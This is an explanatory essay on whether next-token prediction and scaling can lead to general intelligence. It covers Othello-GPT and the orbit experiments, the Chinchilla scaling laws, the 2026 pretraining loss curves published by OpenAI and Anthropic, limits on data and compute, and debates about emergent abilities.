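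Clever prompting has limited benefits. If a user writes that a text comes from a textbook published in 2050, a better predictor is better at recognising that people who write such openings today are writing fiction or experimenting with chatbots. Fine-tuning a model on questions and answers changes the author it has to predict from a random person on the web to a helpful expert, but this expert doesn't know the answers to unsolved problems either.

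Even perfect prediction would produce only a very accurate model of what people write, not omniscience. This limits what a base model will output, but only indirectly what it can work out internally. A model might have abilities that rarely show up in the most likely continuation, and training on results instead of likelihood can bring them out.

New Savanna's *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024) makes a related objection, that Sutskever confuses the world with people's ideas about it. Tokens come from minds that have dealt with the world, so a predictor could at best learn how those minds represent it. This seems right about much of the web, and a model trained on flat-earthers' writing would learn their beliefs. But text also contains measurements, which can hold facts that the person who recorded them never noticed. Johannes Kepler found that Mars moves in an ellipse by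 studying the records of Tycho Brahe, who believed that the Earth stood still and never suspected an ellipse. Training a model to predict Brahe's tables would also reward finding the ellipse.

### Predicting an author and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, so a model trained on human writing need not level off at human ability. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The page's author picked 101 and 103 and multiplied them, but the predictor sees 10,403 first and has to find the factors. With primes of several hundred digits, any laptop can do the multiplication, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors.

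Predicting ordinary text can also be harder than writing it. A scientist writes a results section by recording what happened in the laboratory, but a model has to guess how the experiment came out. An author may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict in one pass per token. Yudkowsky also argues that a person makes an error without trying, but predicting which error that person will make requires knowing them very well, though it doesn't require being prone to the same error.

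He also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Several commenters thought this went too far, because "being a human" is not a task with a fixed difficulty, and more intelligent people are better at it. But the loss still rewards improvement after a model reaches human level, which refutes the claim that human-written data imposes a ceiling. This doesn't show that any real model will get past human level this way. For example, no one expects a language model to learn to factor enormous numbers just to predict a few web pages better.

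### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known argument that prediction cannot produce understanding is a thought experiment that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never visited either island, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

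The octopus handles small talk well. But one day the islander, who still thinks she is talking to a friend, writes that an angry bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give her useful advice. Bender and Koller conclude that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, and that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn it. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors summed up this view by calling a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, with no reference to what they mean.

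One reply is that the octopus had very poor data. It overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model trains on trillions of tokens that include plenty of advice about bears. The octopus also fails when judged by its loss, because it predicts badly what a real friend would have said in an emergency. The story shows that good predictions on ordinary messages can hide a total failure on a rare one, which is a serious problem for judging a model by its average loss. It doesn't show that the failure would remain if predictions improved on all messages, including rare ones.

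Bender and Koller could answer that even perfect advice would be a string of words to which only the reader attaches a meaning. Whether that is true depends on what "understanding" means, but most definitions of AGI concern only what a system can do, and an octopus whose advice reliably saved people from bears would meet them. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also objects to the parrot view, arguing that it confuses levels of description. At the level where a language model is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next piece of sense data, and nobody takes that to settle whether people think.

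Researchers can test the thought experiment's claim that a system trained only on sequences of symbols will learn how the symbols go together but nothing about the situation they describe.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers wrote each game as a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4", and trained an eight-layer decoder on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next square. They did not give the network the board, the disc colours or the rules.

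Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate on unseen games, including those with the missing opening, was 0.02 percent.

They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from a model's internal vectors, here whether a square is black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To check that the network used this information, they edited its internal vectors until the probe classified one square differently, then compared the network's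 predicted moves with the legal moves for the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that cannot arise in a legal game, which the network could not have seen in training.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probes behind the first result were themselves small neural networks, so the probes may have worked out the board instead of the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt. They found that the network records each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. Using these labels, a linear probe, which is too simple to do much computing, read up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly. Adding a single vector at each layer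 was enough to flip a disc in the network's record of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy.

This is good evidence against the strongest form of the parrot view, because predicting symbols led the network to reconstruct the hidden situation that produced them. A defender of Bender and Koller can still point out that people supply the link between the token "E3" and a square on a real board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls such conventions "bridge principles" and treats them as part of the set-up.

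However, the network's internal board is less reliable than the early results suggested. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its full board is correct, presumably because simpler rules work when few squares are empty. A network trained on about 112,000 championship games instead of random ones did worse, and its top prediction was illegal 5 percent of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Keyon Vafa and co-authors showed in 2024 that the championship model could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that the random-games model assigns to illegal moves, which is a stricter test than checking its top prediction. This probability stays low but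 rises through the game to 7.1 percent.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why the network represents the board and why that representation is patchy. Many squares don't affect which moves are currently legal, so tracking them doesn't help predict the next token. Two indirect pressures still favour tracking them. Later positions attend to earlier ones, so the loss on move 40 also adjusts what the network computes at move 10. All positions also share the same parameters, so a feature that is useful at one position tends to appear at others. Rofin and colleagues measured how much each pressure, direct or indirect, contributed over a whole training run. For squares that affected the next move, the combined push towards representing them was between 12.1 and 19.1 on their scale (a 95 percent interval).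 For squares that didn't, it was between 4.4 and 10.1, and the direct contribution from the next token was indistinguishable from zero. So a next-token predictor learns things that only matter later, but less well.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a harder test by asking whether a transformer would resemble Kepler or Isaac Newton. Kepler could predict where planets would be, and Newton later explained why with a law of gravitation that also applies to falling apples and tides.

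Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, wrote the positions out as 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. If the model had based its predictions on Newtonian mechanics, a little extra training should have been enough for it to get the forces right.

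The network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's outputs for each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different laws, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and left out distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the outputs of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

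Vafa and colleagues got similar results with Othello. When they fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one. The models had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move. The researchers emphasise this failure, but their figures also include a result that favours prediction. Pretraining on moves raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75 to 96 percent. That task depends on the board and has little to do with legal moves.

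The orbit experiment is a limited test of Sutskever's argument because the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. A network that had learned these ellipses and how fast planets move along them could not have lowered its loss by also learning about forces. In addition, a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the training data contained almost no information about one of the quantities in the formula. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this second problem by supplying two true forces for each test orbit and by also training a network on pairs of bodies of comparable mass. That network's implied law was wrong too.

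Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified part of the reason in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each one a token, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols. Even after all that training, the network represented positions too imprecisely to compute 1/r² accurately. In a simplified version of the problem, more data improved this representation with diminishing returns, and using fewer bins helped much more.

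Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. When the network could attend to 100 past positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the ellipse from it almost perfectly (R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could attend only to the last two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. So a transformer can learn something like Newton's law from trajectories, but the researchers got this result by limiting how many past positions it could use. In this case the network with the longer memory, which learned Kepler's ellipses, predicted better.

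A physicist could choose between the two accounts by experiment, for example by bringing a second heavy body close to the planet and seeing whether its orbit stays elliptical. A network trained on a fixed set of recordings has only the cases that someone recorded, so the deep account can give a lower loss only if the shallow one fails in some of those cases.

Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five simulated systems, along with the true force at 10 of 450 time steps. They asked for the missing values without telling the models that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor, so the models apparently failed to connect the numbers with Newton's law of gravitation, which all three could have recited. The test was small and the models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

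### What a given amount of loss buys

Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires modelling the causes of text is true in the limit, with a qualification. A perfect predictor would have to capture everything about people and the world that affects some token, but it could ignore anything that never does, just as a model that predicts only perfectly elliptical orbits could ignore the force law. This qualification probably matters less for text than for orbits, because human writing is far more varied than simulated orbits and much of it describes cases where shallow explanations fail.

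Real models fall well short of the best possible prediction. Their training loss is an average over all tokens, so a rare skill can have little effect on it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and having it raises the probability of the correct token from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. That saves 6.6 bits each time, or 0.0000066 bits per token on average. Predicting commas and common words slightly better might save 0.001 bits per token, about 150 times as much. A finite network trained by gradient descent will therefore tend to learn these common patterns first.

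Over a corpus of ten trillion tokens, however, the rare skill would save about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes. An ideal compressor, which has to store its own program along with the compressed text, would include the skill if the skill took up less space than that. The compression argument therefore shows that rare and difficult abilities are worth having, but not that a network of a given size will have acquired them by the time its loss reaches a given value.

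One argument for scaling is that a model can improve only so much on common, easy tokens such as commas. As its predictions for these tokens approach the entropy floor, more of the remaining divergence has to come from tokens that are hard to predict, and some of these are hard because they take thought. If so, each further reduction in loss should depend more on general ability than the one before, though it should also cost more. Whether developers can afford enough of these reductions depends on how quickly loss falls with scale.

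## How loss falls with scale, and how long that can continue

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained transformers of many sizes on different amounts of text and found that the loss fell along smooth power laws. A company could therefore train some small models, extend the line, and estimate how well a huge model would predict before paying for it. Kaplan's group also found that a developer with more computation should use most of it on a larger model, with parameters growing as computation to the power 0.73 and data only to the power 0.27. With ten times the computation, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its 175 billion parameters.

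In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that the recipe from Kaplan's group was wrong, and that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. They thought the error came from not matching the learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the training steps shrink, to the length of each run. To test their conclusion they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on most benchmarks.

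Hoffmann's group summarised their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from using a finite model, which can't represent every pattern in the text. B/D^b is the extra loss from using finite data, because even a very large model can't learn patterns that are missing from its training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

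In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed Hoffmann's data from the published charts and found that the paper's constants fitted it badly. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

### What ten times the computation buys

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. The table starts with a model of Chinchilla's size, and each later row uses ten times the computation of the one before, with parameters and tokens increased by the same factor.

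| Operations | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.025 | 0.021 | 1.863 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.817 |

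Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about a third of the remaining distance between the loss and its floor. The first lowers the loss by 0.053, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.023. If only 1.4 trillion tokens of text were available, the data term would stay at 0.075 and no model, however large, would reach a loss below 1.892.

The floor is the least certain number here. Hoffmann's original constants put it at 1.69, 0.13 lower than the corrected value, yet the two sets of constants agree to within 0.04 on Chinchilla's loss. Both fit the models that DeepMind trained fairly well, but they disagree about the floor, which lies far beyond those models, where nobody has data.

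*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) equates the floor on loss with the entropy left in the text given its context, which only more context can reduce. It also points out that many different programs satisfy the same specification, because programmers choose their own variable names and formatting. Part of the floor on code therefore comes from arbitrary choices, and a model whose loss can fall no further could still write code that always works.

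The formula also doesn't determine the best size for a model that people will use. By the corrected constants, a model with half Chinchilla's parameters would reach the same loss if it trained on 2.6 times as much text. Training would take about 30 percent more computation, but generating each token would take half as much. Companies that serve hundreds of millions of users readily make this trade. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models train on up to 100 times more data than Hoffmann's recipe would give a model of their size.

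Emadi (2026) gives a more general caution in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a review of what scaling studies can support. The laws are precise because the studies behind them keep the model family, data mixture and training procedure fixed. A developer who changes any of these moves to a different curve. Developers change all three constantly, so this matters for the debate about whether scaling has stalled.

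### Reports of a wall

In late 2024 several news outlets reported that the results of larger training runs had disappointed AI companies. Bloomberg reported that a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's large Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That December Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because the internet contains a limited amount of training data.

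OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the reception was cool. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from a rival. GPT-5, which had less pretraining than GPT-4.5, followed that summer, and many people concluded that scaling had stopped working.

Companies may also have had commercial reasons not to release their largest models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (December 2024) relays a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Claude 3.5 Opus had trained successfully and improved as much as scaling predicted. Anthropic reportedly kept the model in-house, using it to generate training data for the smaller Sonnet and to judge answers in Sonnet's later training. Anthropic was charging $75 per million output tokens for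 its previous large model and $15 for Sonnet, so if most of the ability could be moved into the cheaper model, there was little reason to sell the expensive one. The absence of a product is therefore poor evidence that a training run failed. But the report was second-hand, and for two years nobody outside the companies could check the losses.

### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

That changed in November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, describes the data as 13 models measured on a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. On 4 December Anthropic replied with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, who led the 2020 work, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.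 The model-by-model figures for Anthropic below, and several of those for OpenAI, are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | GPT-3.5 about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 | Claude 1 0.313 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o 0.904 | Claude 3 Opus 0.295, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.279 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 0.876, o3 0.902 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.279 |
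| 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761 | Mythos Preview 0.250, Opus 5.5 0.243, Fable 5.2 0.237 |
| November 2026, unreleased | 0.732 | 0.225 |

OpenAI's loss barely moved between 2023 and late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, and then dropped steeply. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the released models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster, though the change was less sharp. It fell by 11 percent in the two years to February 2025, and then by 10 percent in the seven months from April to November 2026, counting the unreleased model.

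Pretraining seems to have stalled for a while at OpenAI, but the claim that it had hit a permanent wall was wrong. The scaling laws give a rough way to check for a stall. OpenAI used to increase computation about a hundredfold for each full version number, which suggests about a tenfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If the exponents from Hoffmann's 2022 experiments apply, that should have removed a third of the distance between GPT-4's loss of 0.91 and the floor. The floor must be below 0.732, because a later model has reached that loss, so GPT-4.5's loss should have been at least 0.06 lower than GPT-4's. It was 0.034 lower. This estimate is crude, because Hoffmann's experiments used general text and OpenAI's test is code, but it fits the reports that Orion disappointed the people who built it.

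The steep fall that followed has mostly mundane explanations. Pachocki attributes it mainly to long-term investments in research and computation and only in small part to AI automating the work, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues that METR should have treated something similar as the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a base model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and that date coincides with the bend in the curve. A few larger runs in quick succession, using computing power that had accumulated in the meantime, would then account for the rest. On this reading, the company was catching up to where it would have been anyway, and extrapolating the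 steep stretch would be a mistake. The data can't yet distinguish a catch-up from a lasting change of pace, but results from a few more models should.

### Reasons to doubt the curves

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who relays the concern, thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. In a small sample, quirks of individual files could matter a good deal.

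OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that splits the same file into fewer, longer tokens raises it, because each token contains more to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 3 percent fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.938 instead of 0.91, and a real improvement of that size would not show up in the loss. Without a correction, the change could make the flat years look flatter than they were. It couldn't easily explain the fall in 2026, which came long after the change.

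A developer can also lower its loss on code by putting more code in the training data. Raschka mentions the proportion of code as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. If OpenAI raised it, some of the fall in loss would reflect improvement on code in particular. Kaplan makes a related point about incentives, according to a summary by 机器之心. Changing how the learning rate decays at the end of training, or letting the format of the test text diverge from that of the training data, can make a base model's loss look worse without hurting the finished product. The measured loss therefore depends partly on choices unrelated to how capable the model will be.

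Microsoft has provided the best check so far. With OpenAI's permission, it measured its base model, MAI-2, on OpenAI's test set and got a loss of 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the figures are comparable. Microsoft presumably did not train on OpenAI's private code, so its result suggests that a loss well below 0.9 does not depend on familiarity with how OpenAI's engineers write. Anthropic's curve is a further check, because it comes from a different company and a different measurement and also steepens in 2026.

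Comparing Anthropic's 0.225 with OpenAI's 0.732 would still be meaningless, because they use different test text. Suleyman suggests that laboratories may have to agree on shared test data and report bits per byte of text, which would cancel out differences between tokenizers.

The most serious problem is that the floor is unknown, because how impressive the recent fall in loss was depends on it. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.902 with o3 to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the floor for this code is 0.5, the distance to it shrank from 0.402 to 0.261, which would take about eleven times the computation by the 2022 exponents. If the floor is 0.7, the distance shrank from 0.202 to 0.061, which would take about 800 times the computation. Nothing published so far rules out either figure. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, progress on the loss will appear to slow while each remaining gain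 brings a larger increase in intelligence. That may well be true, but it is also convenient, since it would make a flattening curve look like good news.

### Scale or method

OpenAI's chart plots loss against release date, so it doesn't show whether loss fell because training runs got larger or because of other improvements. Raschka says he would love to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis.

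Patel and Han ran an experiment to separate improvements in data from improvements in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and so on) and a public training dataset. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, or the reverse. Because the datasets differed so much that comparing losses would have been misleading, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and estimated how much computation the older recipes and datasets would have needed to match the newer ones.

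At 10¹⁹ operations, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better models a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of about 44, or not quite a doubling every year. In 2019 the standard public dataset was some nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 there were datasets scraped from the whole web and filtered by classifiers trained to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

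The runs were about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's, and Patel and Han give good reasons to expect model research to matter more at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, and junk in their training text hurts them badly, whereas large ones can absorb far more text of mixed quality. Much architecture research also aims to keep training runs from breaking down as models, datasets and chip clusters grow. An experiment at 10¹⁹ operations doesn't measure that benefit, because runs that small don't break down. So the factor of 3.7 probably understates what model research has contributed.

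McCandlish, who wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper with Kaplan and co-founded Anthropic, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken under 10²⁶ operations to train, some of them far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that he credited much of the recent gain to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. This is surprising, because the trend in the old GPT series pointed to 10²⁷ operations for GPT-5.

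Kaplan and McCandlish stress that computation still matters enormously. Companies use only part of it for the final run, and the rest goes to running thousands of experiments, generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan and McCandlish also have a stake in the argument, because several American laws use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for regulating a model, and Anthropic wants the threshold lowered to 10²⁵. That would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, though, so it is hard to see the disclosure as self-serving.

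These results are mixed for the strict reading of the scaling claim. Pretraining alone keeps getting better, as that reading requires, but much of the improvement has come from choosing better text and finding better methods, and the strict reading was supposed to need no new ideas. Scaling up alone was a fairly good description of progress from 2018 to 2020, but it is a rather poor one in 2026.

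### Running out of text

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel wrote a debate between a believer in scaling and a sceptic. The sceptic says that high-quality text will run out in 2024. He estimates from scaling curves that an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations to train and need 100,000 times more text than developers have. Patel himself put a 70 percent chance on scaling leading to AGI by 2040, with help from better algorithms and hardware, and thought the outcome depended on whether synthetic data and self-play would work.

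The sceptic was wrong about the date, and the estimate of computation was even less accurate. AI models proved major new theorems in 2026, and if their pretraining took about 10²⁶ operations, as is typical at Anthropic, 10³⁵ was about a billion times too high. The calculation assumed that data and methods would not improve and that the ability would have to come from prediction alone. Reinforcement learning contributed a good deal, so the believer can't credit the result to pretraining alone.

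Text is still finite. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At 300 trillion tokens the formula's data term is about 0.011, so a model trained on all of it by the 2022 methods would be close to its floor. Running out of text would therefore hurt the average loss less than the word "wall" suggests. But the average hides how models do on rare and difficult material, such as specialist research or records of how people do a job over months. Little such text exists, and much more of it would help.

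Synthetic data, meaning text that models write for other models to train on, is the main proposed remedy. In a 2024 experiment, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Quality collapsed within a few generations, and unusual content disappeared first. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that the collapse does not happen if developers keep the human text and add the synthetic text to it, which is closer to what companies do. Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model rephrase messy web pages in cleaner styles and found that training on a mixture of the original and rephrased pages reached the same quality about three times faster than training on the originals alone.

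A model that writes text with no outside input can't add facts about the world that it never learned. It can put what it knows in a form that another network learns more easily, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude 3.5 Opus and Sonnet. It can also add something new if an independent check, such as a proof verifier or a test suite, filters its output, because the check supplies information the model lacked. This works well in mathematics and programming and less well in law or history, where there is no easy way to tell a good new argument from a bad one. It is still unclear whether synthetic text can keep lowering the loss on text outside the fields where output can be checked. Patel and Han did not test this, and they warn that if synthetic text can't, pretraining will lose its main source of progress.

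### Chips, power and money

Limited hardware explains much of the 2025 slowdown. Epoch's You told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics processors at the start of that year. A run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months, while the company also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. Using half of them for one model, he said, "would be pretty irresponsible." Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, but capacity would still have to grow nearly fivefold each year.

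In a 2024 study of the physical limits, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030, about ten thousand times what GPT-4 is thought to have used. Such a run would draw around six gigawatts, the output of about six large nuclear reactors. Epoch also estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4 times a year and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. These estimates predate the news that frontier models were being trained with under 10²⁶ operations. If that is typical, companies are using less than a thousandth of what Epoch thinks will be feasible by 2030, and neither power nor money currently limits a single run.

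Using the whole amount with the methods of 2022 would be inefficient. By the corrected formula, increasing training from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁹ operations would lower the loss from about 1.90 to 1.83. It would also require about 800 trillion tokens, more than twice Epoch's central estimate for all public human writing. A developer with that much computing power would almost certainly benefit more from using most of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which is roughly what the leading companies now do.

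Some leaders of AI companies have also begun to talk about deliberately stopping scaling. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to propose limits on loss that companies would agree not to cross until they can monitor their models better. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. That delay is much shorter than the two years OpenAI apparently lost by accident, but an agreed limit on loss would bind even a developer that had found a cheaper way to train.

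## Whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow

The case for scaling also depends on models gaining new abilities as their loss falls, and by 2022 researchers had noticed that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition, that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that such an ability therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

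That inference is doubtful, because an ability that small models lack can still be predictable. People also use "emergent" in four senses, and an ability often fits one but not another. The word can mean that an ability is sudden, with scores staying at chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbing steeply; that nobody could have forecast it from smaller models; that training wasn't designed to produce it, as with GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples; or merely that it is new. Trivia scores, for example, rise steadily as models grow, so a large model can answer questions that a small one can't, but this improvement is neither sudden nor hard to forecast.

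### Curves that stay flat and then rise

Wei and colleagues collected published scores from several families of models and plotted them against the computation used in training. Each model saw a few worked examples in its input and then had to answer a new question. These are three of the tasks:

| Task | Still near chance | Clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 models below 13 billion parameters | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, 2 × 10²² operations |
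| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects | Models of about 10 billion parameters, 10²² operations | Models of 70 to 280 billion parameters, 3 to 5 × 10²³ operations |
| Word in Context, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and Chinchilla | PaLM with 540 billion parameters, 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations |

The Word in Context result matters most for the debate about decoder-only transformers. When the largest GPT-3 failed at the task, its developers suggested that reading only from left to right might put a model at a disadvantage, and proposed training one of similar size that could also attend to later words. Google's PaLM then did the task with a decoder-only design, trained with about eight times the computation of the largest GPT-3.

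Some techniques also help only above a certain size. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning worked better than asking for the answer directly only when the model had been trained with about 10²³ operations or more.

The scale at which an ability appears can vary with the model family and training method, though. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much computation as GPT-3 to beat chance on the same arithmetic test. One team found that fine-tuning on instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but another team soon got it to work with 11 billion. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 did not, perhaps because its training data was better.

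Those 14 tasks come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Its creators found abrupt jumps on a number of tasks, but also found that the jumps could hide earlier progress. Wei and colleagues confirmed this on six of the tasks. While the small models' scores stayed near chance, the loss on the correct answers was already falling, so the models were giving those answers more probability.

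### The objection that the metric makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this observation into a general explanation. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, then

exact-match score = p^L

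Independence isn't quite true, as they admit, but the approximation shows the effect. Here is what happens with ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five expected mistakes but raises the score by only 11 points, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one expected mistake and raises the score by 55 points. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would have about a 90% chance of getting them all wrong, and a reader would then conclude that it could not do the task.

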